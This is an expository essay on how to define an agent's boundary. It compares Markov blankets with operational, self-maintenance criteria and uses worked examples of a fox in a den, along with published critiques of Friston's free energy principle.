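# Where an agent ends: Markov blankets and operational boundaries

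## What does it mean to ask where an agent ends?

In philosophy and theoretical biology, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings by itself and in pursuit of some goal or norm. People are the clearest examples, and many authors also count bacteria. Describing what an agent senses or does requires knowing where it ends, because sensing is an effect of the outside on the inside and action is an effect of the inside on the outside. One way to find the boundary is to look for a set of variables that accounts for all the statistical dependence between the inside and the outside. Another is to draw the boundary around what keeps the agent alive.

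When a woman puts on a coat and walks out into the snow, it is hard to say where she ends. Anatomically, her skin seems to be the edge, because her body grows it, repairs it and feels through it. But the wind no longer reaches most of her skin. It cools the coat, which cools the air trapped underneath, which cools her, so the weather now meets her a few centimetres further out. The coat moves with her, and on a cold enough day she would die without it. There is also a case for including the trapped air, since it provides much of the insulation and stays warm only because her body heats it. The air in her lungs is well inside the outline of her body, though it was outside a moment ago. Yet when she takes off the coat at home, nobody thinks she has lost a part of herself.

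The British psychiatrist Ashby described the same difficulty in *Design for a Brain* (1952), using the example of a mechanic with an artificial arm who is repairing an engine. We can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Ashby granted that anatomy gives an obvious dividing line, but argued that the line blurs when we consider function. This also happens within the body. A child has to learn to chew bread without biting its tongue, so from the standpoint of the cerebral cortex, both bread and tongue are external things to be managed.

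### Agency, membership and persistence

The question "where does the agent end?" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

Someone may be asking whether the system is an agent at all, which we can call the question of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), mention a bird that glides on the wind and a patient whose hands shake from Parkinson's disease. People can agree on where each body ends, but they may still disagree about whether gliding and trembling are things that the bird and the patient do or things that happen to them.

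The coat raises a question of membership, meaning which things now belong to the system. This is separate from the question of agency, since the woman is an agent with or without the coat. Membership can also have an answer where there is no agent. Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), proposes that the parts of an entity belong together when every part makes every other part more probable. His intuition is that we rarely find part of an organism without the rest. Soap bubbles have this property too, so Biehl counts them as entities, though not as agents.

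Asking where an agent ends can also mean asking about persistence, or whether an agent found later is the same one. Gliders show that this can remain unanswered even when we know exactly what belongs to the agent at every moment, which is the question of membership. A glider is a small pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. It travels diagonally, so after some steps it occupies none of the cells it started from. Researchers have built filters that pick out gliders at each step, but Biehl observes that when two gliders collide and one comes out, these filters don't determine which of the two it is, if either. *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025) draws the same distinction in terms of space and time, with a membrane or similar surface bounding an entity in space, and birth and death bounding it in time.

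There is a reasonable case for treating whether an individual exists and what belongs to it as a single question. Barandiaran and colleagues make individuality a condition of agency, and they hold that agents go on defining themselves as individuals through what they do. The enactive tradition in cognitive science, which studies minds as activities of living bodies, goes further. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) takes from it the principle that an identity arises whenever a precarious network of processes becomes operationally closed, meaning that the processes sustain one another but would each run down alone. If that is right, as it may well be, one condition settles both questions. But this is a substantial claim about how the answers are related, and checking it requires asking the questions separately first.

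### Variables, states and interfaces

Both ways of drawing the edge use variables rather than organs or surfaces. Ashby defined a variable as a measurable quantity with a definite numerical value at every instant, and his rule of thumb was to ask whether a pointer on a dial could show it. A grandfather clock's variables include the angle of its pendulum, the height of its driving weight and the reading of its minute hand. In the coat case, one might choose the woman's heart rate, the temperatures of her skin, the trapped air and the cloth, and the wind speed. A system's state is the set of values its variables have at one instant.

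Ashby defined a system as a list of variables chosen by an experimenter. Every real object has infinitely many variables, so the experimenter has to ignore most of them. This definition therefore does not determine where an agent ends. Ashby defined an organism's environment as the variables that affect the organism and those that its behaviour changes. That definition does not determine where an agent ends either, because it assumes that the organism has already been identified.

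An interface consists of the variables through which a system and its surroundings affect each other at a given time. For heat, the woman's interface without the coat includes the temperature of her skin and of the air touching it. Putting on the coat changes how the cold reaches her before anything in her body changes. An interface does not have to form a continuous surface. Light from a distant mountain reaches her eyes without passing through the coat, and the ground acts on her through the soles of her boots.

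Even a complete list of the relevant variables can leave it unclear which ones belong to the agent. Ashby described a cyclist's balance using four quantities: the angle of the handlebars, the sideways speed of the points where the wheels touch the road, the sideways distance from the line between those points to the spot directly below the rider's centre of gravity, and the rider's tilt from the vertical. He assigned all four to the rider's environment, then remarked that the tilt could just as well be assigned to the rider. The bicycle's motion is the same under either assignment.

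### Conditional independence

The statistical approach also relies on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them gives you no further information about the other.

Suppose that someone watches a fox in its den on 100 winter nights, half of them frosty. Each night the observer notes whether there is frost outside, whether the den is cold or warm, and whether the fox shivers. The made-up counts are these:

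| Outside | Den | Nights | Nights on which the fox shivers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Frost | Cold | 40 | 32 |
| Frost | Warm | 10 | 2 |
| No frost | Cold | 10 | 8 |
| No frost | Warm | 40 | 8 |

Frost is plainly informative about shivering. The fox shivers on 34 of the 50 frosty nights (68%) and on only 16 of the 50 others (32%). Now look only at the nights when the den was cold. With frost outside the fox shivers on 32 of 40, and without frost on 8 of 10, which is 80% both times. On nights with a warm den the figure is 20% both times. Once the observer knows the temperature of the den, news of frost adds nothing:

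P(shivering | den, frost) = P(shivering | den)

The same holds in the other direction. Given that the den is cold, the chance of frost outside is 80% whether or not the fox shivers. The den's temperature screens the fox off from the frost. Frost still affects the fox, but in this example only through the den's temperature. Once we know that temperature, knowing whether there is frost doesn't help us predict whether the fox shivers.

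Suppose next that the den has a crack, and that on frosty nights a draught blows straight onto the fox. The fox now shivers on 38 of the 40 nights with both frost and a cold den (95%), but still on 80% of the nights with a cold den and no frost. The screening has failed because frost now affects the fox through the draught as well as through the den's temperature. Adding the draught to the known variables may restore it. In real records the two percentages would never match exactly, so an observer would have to judge whether a remaining difference was larger than chance would produce.

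### The two criteria

The other approach relies on essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for the system to survive, such as body temperature or blood pressure. The length of an animal's hair is not essential, because it can change a great deal without putting the animal's life at risk.

The statistical criterion places the edge of an agent at its Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the system's internal variables statistically independent of the external ones. The agent consists of the internal variables and the blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for probabilistic networks, and *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) used the blanket as a boundary for living things.

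The operational criterion includes in the agent the components and processes that together keep its essential variables within their limits. Something belongs to the agent because it helps maintain these variables, regardless of what it is made of or where it is. The criterion combines Ashby's essential variables with the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary.

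Neither criterion assumes that an agent ends at its skin. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* states that a blanket need not coincide with an organism's biophysical boundary. Not all authors see the criteria as rivals. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), self-maintaining processes generate the boundary between organism and environment, and the Markov blanket describes that boundary statistically. On this view, the two criteria should identify the same boundary, and a case where they identified different ones would count against the view.

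### Five tests for a criterion

A criterion for the edge of an agent has to do more than give a plausible answer for a cat or a bacterium. It should pass five tests:

1. It picks out few candidates.
2. It follows an agent whose interface changes.
3. It separates agents from things such as rocks and flames.
4. Researchers can check its verdicts by measurement or intervention.
5. It does not need someone to have located the agent beforehand.

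The first test is needed because there are so many ways to divide a system. If each of twenty variables can go either inside or outside, there are 2²⁰ possible divisions, a little over a million. An observer is free to draw any of them, and for Barandiaran and colleagues the problem of individuality is to justify one choice among so many. Their example of a poor justification is the "workplace" that consists of a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp, which are grouped together only because somebody finds it useful. A criterion can pass the first test and still pick out a few boundaries rather than one. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes layers of boundaries nested inside one another, from single cells up to whole human beings. A criterion that picked out a cell, an organ and the woman in the coat would still rule out nearly all the possible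 divisions.

An argument from Biehl supports the second test. If some known agents have a certain property, he reasons, a definition of entities that makes the property impossible must be wrong, because it excludes things it should cover. Living cells replace their molecules throughout their lives, so a definition cannot tie an agent to a fixed set of parts. The same reasoning applies to an animal that changes the route by which cold reaches it. The argument shows that a criterion must allow for change, but not which changes an agent can go through and still be the same agent.

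The third test includes both rocks and flames because they are hard cases for opposite reasons. A rock keeps its outline for thousands of years without doing anything to maintain it, so a criterion based only on persistence would count it as an agent. A candle flame constantly burns new material while keeping roughly the same shape, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so a criterion based only on activity and turnover would count it too. This test concerns agency more than membership. A rock does have an edge, and a criterion that finds it is wrong only if it also calls the rock an agent. Failing this test therefore wouldn't show that a criterion's answers about membership are wrong.

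Ashby is a good guide to the fourth test. To distinguish natural systems from arbitrary lists of variables, he asked for a definition in the form of a test that anyone could apply objectively and that agreed with common sense in undisputed cases. He added that a few lines of argument could not establish such a definition and that only use would show whether it was sound. His basic experiment was to set the variables to chosen values, release some of them, control the rest, and record what followed. Intervention matters because watching is sometimes not enough. If the woman wears her coat on every cold day and on no warm one, records of her skin temperature cannot separate the effect of the coat from that of the weather, but we can separate them by asking her to take it off in the cold.

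The fifth test is the easiest to fail without noticing. A common way to model an agent mathematically is to use one random variable for the agent at each time and another for its environment, then study how they interact. Biehl deliberately avoids this because it assumes that there is an agent and which part of the world it is. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent is an individual only because an observer has marked it off, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer to do the same, and so on without end. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity from people, whereas an organism has an identity of its own. The regress is a serious problem for a theory in which the observer's choice makes the agent an individual, but not for someone who only needs a working division. Ashby called the line between organism and environment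 partly arbitrary, which was not a problem for him because he treated the two as one system throughout and divided it only for convenience of description.

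## How does a Markov blanket separate inside from outside?

In the den without a draught, a single variable screened the fox off from the frost. But an organism and its surroundings usually affect each other by many routes, and testing every possible set of variables would take far too long. With Pearl's rule, we can instead find a screening set from a diagram of which variables influence which.

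### Parents, children and co-parents

The diagram is a directed graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first variable directly influences the second. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and its children are the nodes its own arrows point to. Pearl's rule is for graphs without loops, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Such a graph becomes a Bayesian network once each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete set of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

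P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, or co-parents. Given the values of these, the variable is independent of everything else in the network. (Some authors call any screening set a blanket and reserve "Markov boundary" for the smallest one.)

To see the rule at work, we can add to the story of the fox. When the fox shivers, its bedding rustles. Mice in the wall of the den make the same sound, and there are more of them after an autumn with plenty of beech nuts. The rustling sometimes wakes a badger next door. This gives seven variables:

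frost → den temperature → shivering → rustling → badger wakes

beech nuts → mice → rustling

If the inside is the fox's shivering, the blanket consists of three variables. The den temperature is the shivering's parent, the rustling of the bedding is its child, and the mice are a co-parent because they also influence the rustling. Frost, beech nuts and the badger are outside. Ordinarily, the badger being awake is some evidence that the fox is shivering. But someone who already knows whether the bedding rustled learns nothing more about the shivering from the badger.

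Pearl blankets were a way to save computation. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues give an example with 18 unknown variables, where updating the estimate of one variable would normally involve averaging over the other 17. Its blanket has six members, so averaging over those six is enough. They also point out that someone has to choose the inside before the rule can identify a blanket. If we choose the rustling instead of the shivering, the blanket becomes shivering, mice and badger. Pearl's rule therefore requires us to locate the agent beforehand, unless something else chooses the inside.

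### Why the co-parents are needed

The mice belong to the blanket, even though they and the fox don't affect each other in this story, because both influence the rustling. This makes the rustling a collider, a variable influenced by two others, called its parents. Knowing a collider's value can make its parents dependent on each other even if they were independent before.

Consider 50 nights with a cold den after a good autumn for beech nuts, and 50 after a poor one. The fox shivers on 40 of the 50 nights in each case, as it did before. Suppose the mice are present on 40 of the nights after the good autumn but only 10 after the poor one, regardless of what the fox does. The bedding rustles whenever the fox shivers, the mice are present, or both. These are the nights with rustling:

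| Autumn | Mice | Nights with rustling | Nights on which the fox shivers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Good | Present | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Good | Absent | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Poor | Present | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Poor | Absent | 32 | 32 (100%) |

The fox shivers on 80% of cold-den nights after either a good or a poor autumn, so an observer who ignores the sound can learn nothing about the fox from the beech nut harvest. If the observer hears rustling but does not check for mice, the harvest becomes evidence about the fox. The fox is shivering on 40 of the 48 rustling nights (83%) after a good autumn and 40 of 42 (95%) after a poor one, because mice are a less likely explanation for the noise when food was scarce. If the observer also checks for mice, the harvest adds no information about the fox, which shivers on 80% of the rustling nights with mice and 100% of those without, whatever the autumn was like.

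So the den temperature and the rustling alone do not screen the fox from the outside. A blanket that includes a child lets information through from the child's other parents unless it includes those parents too.

### Internal, sensory, active and external states

A living thing changes its surroundings, and the surroundings change it in return, so a graph of their influences contains loops. Friston therefore describes the system with equations for how its variables change over time. He divides the variables into internal states μ, external states η, and a blanket b made up of sensory states s and active states a. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write the partition as follows:

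| States | Rate of change | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| External | dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + ω₁ | Internal states |
| Sensory | ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + ω₂ | Internal states |
| Active | da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + ω₃ | External states |
| Internal | dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + ω₄ | External states |

Each f gives the average rate of change for the current values of the variables in its brackets, and each ω is a random fluctuation independent of the others. Inside and outside are separate because internal states do not appear in the equations for external and sensory states, and external states do not appear in those for active and internal states.

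In Friston's account of a cell, the internal states are the cell's interior, the sensory states are the surface of its membrane, and the active states are structures such as the protein filaments just beneath. A chemical outside the cell can change the interior only by first changing the membrane. The names "sensory" and "active" can mislead, though, because in the equations sensory states can also influence the outside directly, and active states can influence the inside directly. Friston and colleagues accept this, and say that we do act on the world through our sense organs, since muscles and other moving parts mostly lie beneath a sensitive surface.

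Sengupta and Friston (2017), in *Sentient Self-Organization*, show why the extra states are needed. They begin with two fields of waves, one representing an agent and the other its environment, that influence each other directly. This pair has no blanket, and nothing in its equations separates the agent from its environment. They then add a sensory field that carries influence inwards and an active field that carries it outwards. For a blanket, they require at least that internal states do not directly influence sensory states and that external states do not directly influence active states.

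Co-parents are hard to classify as sensory or active. In his 2013 paper, Friston counts a blanket state as sensory if external states influence it and as active if they do not. By that rule the mice are a sensory state of the fox, because the nut harvest influences them, even though they never affect the fox. Bruineberg and colleagues found that other papers define sensory states as the parents of internal states and active states as their children, which leaves the mice without a label.

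### The primordial soup

Friston's 2013 paper also includes a simulation of a "primordial soup", meant to show that blankets form by themselves when things interact only at short range. The soup contains 128 subsystems, which can be thought of as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and an electrochemical state made up of three quantities that vary chaotically. This state responds to the average state of the subsystems within one unit of distance. Subsystems repel each other strongly at close range, and those in similar electrochemical states also attract each other weakly. Friction slows them, and a pull towards the centre stops them from drifting apart. Friston chose a third of the subsystems at random and made them "closed", meaning they could not influence the others electrochemically.

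He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds. The subsystems first flew apart, then fell back towards the centre and settled into a restless clump. To look for a blanket in the clump, he drew up a coupling matrix A with one row and one column per subsystem. A column has a 1 for each subsystem that the column's own subsystem influenced at any time in the last 256 seconds, and a 0 for each of the others. Reading down a column therefore gives a subsystem's children, and reading along a row gives its parents. Friston then calculated a second matrix:

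B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The first term picks out each subsystem's children, the second picks out its parents, and the third picks out all the parents of its children, which adds the co-parents. For the fox, the column of B for shivering would pick out rustling, den temperature, mice and shivering itself.

Friston used the principal eigenvector of B to choose the inside. It gives each subsystem a score, which is high if the subsystem has many links to others that also score highly. He took the eight subsystems with the highest scores as internal. The blanket was every other subsystem linked in B to at least one of those eight. It had 38 members, almost five times as many as the inside, and the remaining 82 subsystems were external.

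When Friston plotted the positions, the eight internal subsystems lay close together with the blanket around them. The active members supported the sensory ones, much as a cell's skeleton supports its membrane. The internal subsystems' electrochemical activity predicted the movements of some external subsystems, and for five of the 82 the prediction was better than the best result in a control where he reversed the external record in time. A blanket allows inside and outside to be closely related in this way, as long as the blanket accounts for the relation. Friston also stopped the active, sensory and internal subsystems, separately, from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. Each time the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while the undamaged one held together.

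The simulation is weaker evidence for blankets than it looks in the picture. Bruineberg and colleagues remark that particles with short-range interactions will unsurprisingly have their neighbours around them. The procedure would give a blanket for any eight subsystems, and Friston chose the number eight. Bruineberg and colleagues also object that the matrix contains only electrochemical influences, although the subsystems push and pull one another too. Friston uses one matrix for both kinds of coupling because both depend on distance. But a closed subsystem still repels its neighbours even though its column in the matrix is empty, so the matrix can miss a co-parent and give a blanket that is too small.

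A more basic problem is that Friston inferred the screening from the matrix instead of measuring it. Two subsystems that are not closed influence each other whenever they are in range, so the soup's graph is full of loops, and Pearl's rule does not cover such graphs. To apply the rule, we have to redraw each subsystem at every moment, with arrows running only forward in time. It then matters whether the blanket should screen inside from outside at one moment or over a stretch of time.

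### Steady-state blankets and path blankets

A steady-state blanket works at a single moment. We let the system run until the probabilities of its states no longer change, then ask whether the blanket's present values make the inside and outside independent:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Friston's 2013 paper used this notion, measuring probability by the share of time a system spends in each state over the long run. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* gives a convenient test for variables with a joint bell-curve distribution. The test uses the inverse of their covariance matrix, called the precision matrix. The blanket screens internal variables from external ones if every entry linking an internal variable to an external one is zero.

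A path blanket screens one history from another. If we write η[0,T] for everything the external states do between time 0 and time T, and likewise for the others, the condition is:

P(η[0,T], μ[0,T] | b[0,T]) = P(η[0,T] | b[0,T]) P(μ[0,T] | b[0,T])

One of the two conditions can hold without the other because both sides of a blanket retain effects of the past. Suppose the fox loses fat during long spells in a cold den, while the same cold weather lets snow build up outside. We can infer little about the past month from the den's temperature tonight, so even if we know that temperature, deep snow is still evidence that the fox is thin. Tonight's temperature therefore does not screen the fox from the snow. If we know the den's temperature on every night of the month, the snow gives no further evidence about the fox's fat, because the cold affected it only through the den.

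Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, see little reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given the sensory and active states at one moment, and often good reason to expect them not to be. Given the whole history of those states, independence follows under mild assumptions. Friston and colleagues also find the version based on whole histories more straightforward. Their steady-state argument needs extra restrictions on how the system circulates among its states, and *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) works out some of the conditions under which a lack of direct influence between inside and outside is enough for a blanket. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) objects that the early literature assumed this was enough, and *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*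 (2026) tests the steady-state condition on spots in a simulated chemical reaction.

### When a path blanket holds

The path version follows from the four equations above by sorting factors into two groups. It is easiest to see if time moves in small steps. Write η′ for the value of η one step later, and similarly for the other variables. Because the random fluctuations are independent, the probability of the next state given the present one is a product:

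P(η′ | η, s, a) × P(s′ | η, s, a) × P(a′ | s, a, μ) × P(μ′ | s, a, μ)

The probability of a whole history, given its starting state, is the product of these terms over all the steps. Internal states never appear in the first two factors, and external states never appear in the last two. We can therefore collect all the factors of the first sort into one function G and all the factors of the second sort into another function H:

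P(history | start) = G(external history, blanket history) × H(internal history, blanket history)

When the blanket's history is fixed, G varies only with the external history and H only with the internal history. The probability is then a function of the external history multiplied by a function of the internal history, so the two histories are independent given the blanket's history. The argument doesn't require the system to have reached a steady state.

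The argument assumes that the starting state is known. If it is unknown, the argument also requires the inside and outside to be independent at the start, given the blanket. For example, if a cold autumn had already made the fox thin before the observer arrived, its condition could still be correlated with the snow in a way that the later record of the blanket does not explain.

The derivation also depends on each blanket variable taking direct input from only one side, though it may also take input from other blanket variables. If a blanket variable takes input from both sides, its factor is P(b′ | η, b, μ), which contains both η and μ and so belongs in neither group. The variable is a collider, and we are conditioning on it because its next value is part of the history we are holding fixed.

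Let η and μ be independent with variance 1, and let the next value of the blanket be b′ = η + μ + noise, where the noise is random with variance σ². Given b′, the correlation between η and μ is −1/(1 + σ²), which is −0.5 when the noise has variance 1. This correlation arises because the probability of b′ depends on (b′ − η − μ)², and expanding that square gives a term in ημ that cannot be separated into one part for η and another for μ. Very strong noise makes the correlation small, because b′ then reveals little about either quantity. The terms separate in some special cases, but the screening generally fails.

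Den temperature was a good blanket variable for the fox only because we left out the fox's body heat, which matters in a small den. If the den stayed mild through a hard frost, the fox was probably giving off a lot of heat, so we can learn something about the fox from the frost even when we have a complete record of the den's temperature.

Some published statements of the path version leave out this condition. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, use s for the external variables and z for the internal ones. In their equations 4 to 6, the change in s depends on s and b, the change in b depends on s, b and z, and the change in z depends on b and z. They then state in equation 7 that the histories of s and z are independent given the history of b. This does not follow in general, because their equation for b allows input from both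 s and z. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, make the same claim about the same kind of blanket, although their later version, with separate sensory and active variables, does satisfy the condition. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also states that inside and outside are, in general, independent given the blanket's path.

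Beck and Ramstead explain their result by saying that an observed blanket path can be treated as a known force driving two separate subsystems. This would be right if an experimenter imposed the path. Someone who heats and cools the den on a timetable learns nothing about the fox from the temperatures, because the timetable produced them. But when someone only watches the den, its temperature is evidence about everything that influenced it, including the fox and the frost together.

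Friston and colleagues use the one-sided equations, so their conclusion holds, but they state the condition too loosely. They say that internal and external paths are independent given the blanket if and only if neither side's rate of change depends on the other side. Beck and Ramstead's equations also meet that condition. In their derivation, Friston and colleagues instead require that ∂²f/∂η∂μ = 0, but this isn't enough either, because the mixed derivative of η + μ is zero and that sum is the collider in the example above. The condition must be that no blanket variable takes direct input from both sides, as Sengupta and Friston required in 2017.

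### A blanket two layers thick

A collider can prevent a path blanket without preventing a steady-state blanket. Suppose three beads sit in a thick, warm liquid, with springs joining the left and right beads to the middle one and another spring joining the middle bead to a fixed post. At thermal equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement depends on the energy in the springs. No spring joins the two outer beads, so their positions at any moment are independent given the middle bead's position at that moment. The middle bead is therefore a steady-state blanket. It is not a path blanket, because both outer beads pull on it, which makes its history a collider. If the middle bead stayed still while the left one was pulling hard, the right one was probably pulling the other way. The fox and the snow were the opposite case, with screening by the history but not by the state at a single moment,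 so neither kind of blanket guarantees the other.

Adding a fourth bead to the chain gives a path blanket. The order is now outside, outer blanket, inner blanket, inside, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Influence can run both ways along every spring, but only neighbours affect each other directly, so neither blanket bead takes direct input from both the outside and the inside. In Friston's terms, the outer blanket bead is sensory and the inner one is active.

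This is also why co-parents matter in the soup. An internal subsystem directly influences its near neighbours, which also respond to subsystems further out. A blanket made only of these neighbours would consist largely of colliders, but Pearl's rule adds the next layer as co-parents. The woman's coat and the air trapped beneath it have the same arrangement for heat, as long as no wind blows through the cloth. Her skin exchanges heat with the trapped air, the air with the cloth, and the cloth with the weather.

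## Does a physical boundary guarantee a Markov blanket?

A membrane, shell or coat limits which things can affect each other directly, so it is natural to expect anything with such a boundary to have a Markov blanket. Friston argued for this in general terms in a 2013 paper. He reasoned that if systems interact only over short distances, then distant systems must be conditionally independent given what lies between them, so blankets should appear wherever forces are short-range. If he is right, we can find an agent's blanket by finding its surface.

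The claim is about steady-state blankets, which screen inside from outside at a single moment, and not about path blankets. Friston had reason to want steady-state blankets because the original derivation of his free energy principle relied on them. According to that principle, we can describe the inside of a system with a blanket as inferring what is happening outside.

### Boundaries without blankets

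Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that Friston and his co-authors had defined a blanket in two ways. In 2013 they defined it by which states may influence which, as in the four one-sided equations, and in later papers by conditional independence at steady state. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither property implies the other.

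Their first example has one external variable η, one sensory variable s, one active variable a and one internal variable μ:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ds/dt = −s − ⅔η − ⅔a + noise

da/dt = −a − ⅔s − ⅔μ + noise

dμ/dt = −μ − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

Independent noise of equal strength disturbs all four variables. Neither η nor μ appears in the other's equation, s takes no input from μ, and a takes none from η, so the boundary is as complete as Friston's equations require. The steady state is jointly Gaussian, so a Markov blanket requires the η–μ entry of the precision matrix to be zero. That entry is −12/85, and η and μ still have a correlation of about 0.15 when s and a are known.

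As in the example of the thin fox and the deep snow, s and a both affect η and μ, but the present values of s and a don't reveal their earlier effects.

The second example has a Markov blanket but no proper boundary. Biehl and colleagues set the existing influences to −½ and restored the missing ones, so that the outside acts directly on the inside and the active variable, and the inside acts directly on the outside and the sensory variable. When each restored influence has a strength of about −0.08, they exactly cancel the leftover correlation, and the sensory and active variables screen the outside from the inside. A slightly different strength would break the screening. It would therefore be wrong to infer a physical barrier from finding this blanket in data.

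Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted that neither property generally implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only to systems with both, and conceded that the early papers had not made this explicit. They also added the assumption that solenoidal flow never couples external or sensory states with active or internal ones. Solenoidal flow is the part of the system's average motion at steady state that circulates among equally probable states, much as stirred tea keeps turning in a cup while its surface keeps the same shape. The rest of the average motion carries the system towards more probable states, against the scattering effect of noise.

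The first example breaks that assumption because its circulation couples η with a, and s with μ, so the narrower theory doesn't cover it. The reply makes the theory consistent, but it means that a physical boundary no longer guarantees a Markov blanket. A membrane can stop molecules from crossing without stopping this kind of circulation, so we can't tell from the membrane alone whether the assumption holds.

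Biehl and colleagues showed that a related but stronger assumption about circulation turns the system into a chain, like the four beads on springs, running from external to sensory to active to internal states. Sensory states then no longer affect internal states directly, so Biehl and colleagues doubted that "sensory" was still the right name. Friston and colleagues regard such a chain as a special case that may be very common where coupling is short-range, as in a cell whose membrane lies over its skeleton.

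### What feedback does to screening

The counterexamples prove that a boundary can lack a blanket, but they don't tell us how often this happens. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, took up that question for linear systems with weak coupling, where they could calculate the answer term by term. Write C with two subscripts for the strength of an influence, so that C_ηs is the influence of s on η. With one variable of each kind and noise of unit strength, the precision entry between outside and inside is approximately

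H_ημ ≈ −¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

Each product in the sum belongs to one blanket variable and multiplies its influence on the outside by its influence on the inside. A blanket variable that influences both sides has related effects on both. The sum is zero if the two products happen to cancel, or if each blanket variable influences only one side, as in a one-way loop where the outside affects the sensory state, which affects the inside, which affects the active state, which affects the outside. The sum is also zero when the blanket is two layers thick. With stronger coupling, longer routes round the loop generally restore the dependence.

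Symmetric coupling is the main exception. If the variables in every pair influence each other equally, as beads on springs do, the steady state has a blanket whenever inside and outside have no direct link. The full formula has another term, of opposite sign, for blanket variables that take input from both sides. In the chain of three beads, the middle bead both pushes on its neighbours and responds to them, and the two terms cancel. Aguilera and colleagues consider such symmetry unusual in living things, which often exchange energy and matter asymmetrically with their surroundings.

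They also found that the assumption about circulation is hard to satisfy. To first order, the circulation between external and active states is proportional to the direct influence of active states on external ones, so removing the circulation removes that influence. The same is true of the direct influence of sensory states on internal ones, so a weakly coupled system reduces to the chain.

Aguilera and colleagues conclude that Markov blankets exist only for a very narrow range of parameters. This is true of exact blankets, but the formula has no first-order term, so weak coupling leaves only a small dependence between inside and outside. If every influence in the four-variable system is a tenth as strong as each variable's own return to zero, the correlation between inside and outside given the blanket is about 0.005, which few experiments on an organism could detect.

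Linear systems are a special case, and Friston has objected that they describe living things poorly. Aguilera and three colleagues therefore studied nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. They measured conditional mutual information, which is how much we can still learn about one variable from another once we know a third. It is zero only when the third variable completely screens off the other two from each other, and unlike correlation, it detects any form of dependence.

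One of their models had six switches that influenced one another, but no inside switch was directly coupled to an outside one. The team calculated the steady state exactly for 10,000 random sets of couplings. With symmetric couplings, the conditional mutual information was zero. With asymmetric couplings, it rose with the system's distance from equilibrium. They measured that distance by how easily one could tell a recording of the system from the same recording played backwards. This result poses a difficulty for a theory of living things, because organisms are far from equilibrium.

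Their other model joined two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. An earlier paper by Friston and others had replaced the true steady state with a bell curve, and claimed a blanket only for that approximation. From ten million simulated runs, the team found that inside and outside were dependent given the proposed blanket. An approximation can therefore have a blanket that the system itself lacks.

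### Large systems and approximate blankets

All these examples have four or six variables, while a cell has billions of molecules. Heins and Da Costa answered Aguilera and colleagues in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They agreed that missing influences do not in general produce a blanket, then worked out when they do. Suppose that the steady state is a bell curve and that circulation does not cross between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other. In a linear system, a blanket then exists if, for every external variable η and internal variable μ, the following sum over the sensory variables is zero:

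Σₛ Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

Q_ηs is the circulation between η and a sensory variable, and H_sμ is the precision entry between that sensory variable and μ. A sensory variable contributes to the sum only if it is linked to both η and μ. Heins and Da Costa argue that if links are local and therefore few, a large system will rarely have such a variable, so the sum will usually vanish. As a rough illustration, suppose η and μ are each linked to five sensory variables picked at random. The chance that they share none is 19% with 20 sensory variables and 97.5% with 1,000. Nonlinear systems need a further condition, that the circulation between two variables depends only on those two.

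*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further and claims that the probability of finding a blanket tends to one as systems of a very general class grow. Blankets would then be rare in small systems but almost always present in large ones, which include most physical systems. The study of switches and Lorenz systems called the appeal to high dimension speculation, since nobody had tested it on larger models.

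There is also reason to doubt that the argument helps with a thin membrane, because the links in a cell are not random. A molecule just inside the membrane and one just outside it adjoin the same patch, and making the rest of the cell larger does not separate them. The argument seems better suited to showing that most pairs of variables are independent given the blanket than to showing that every pair is.

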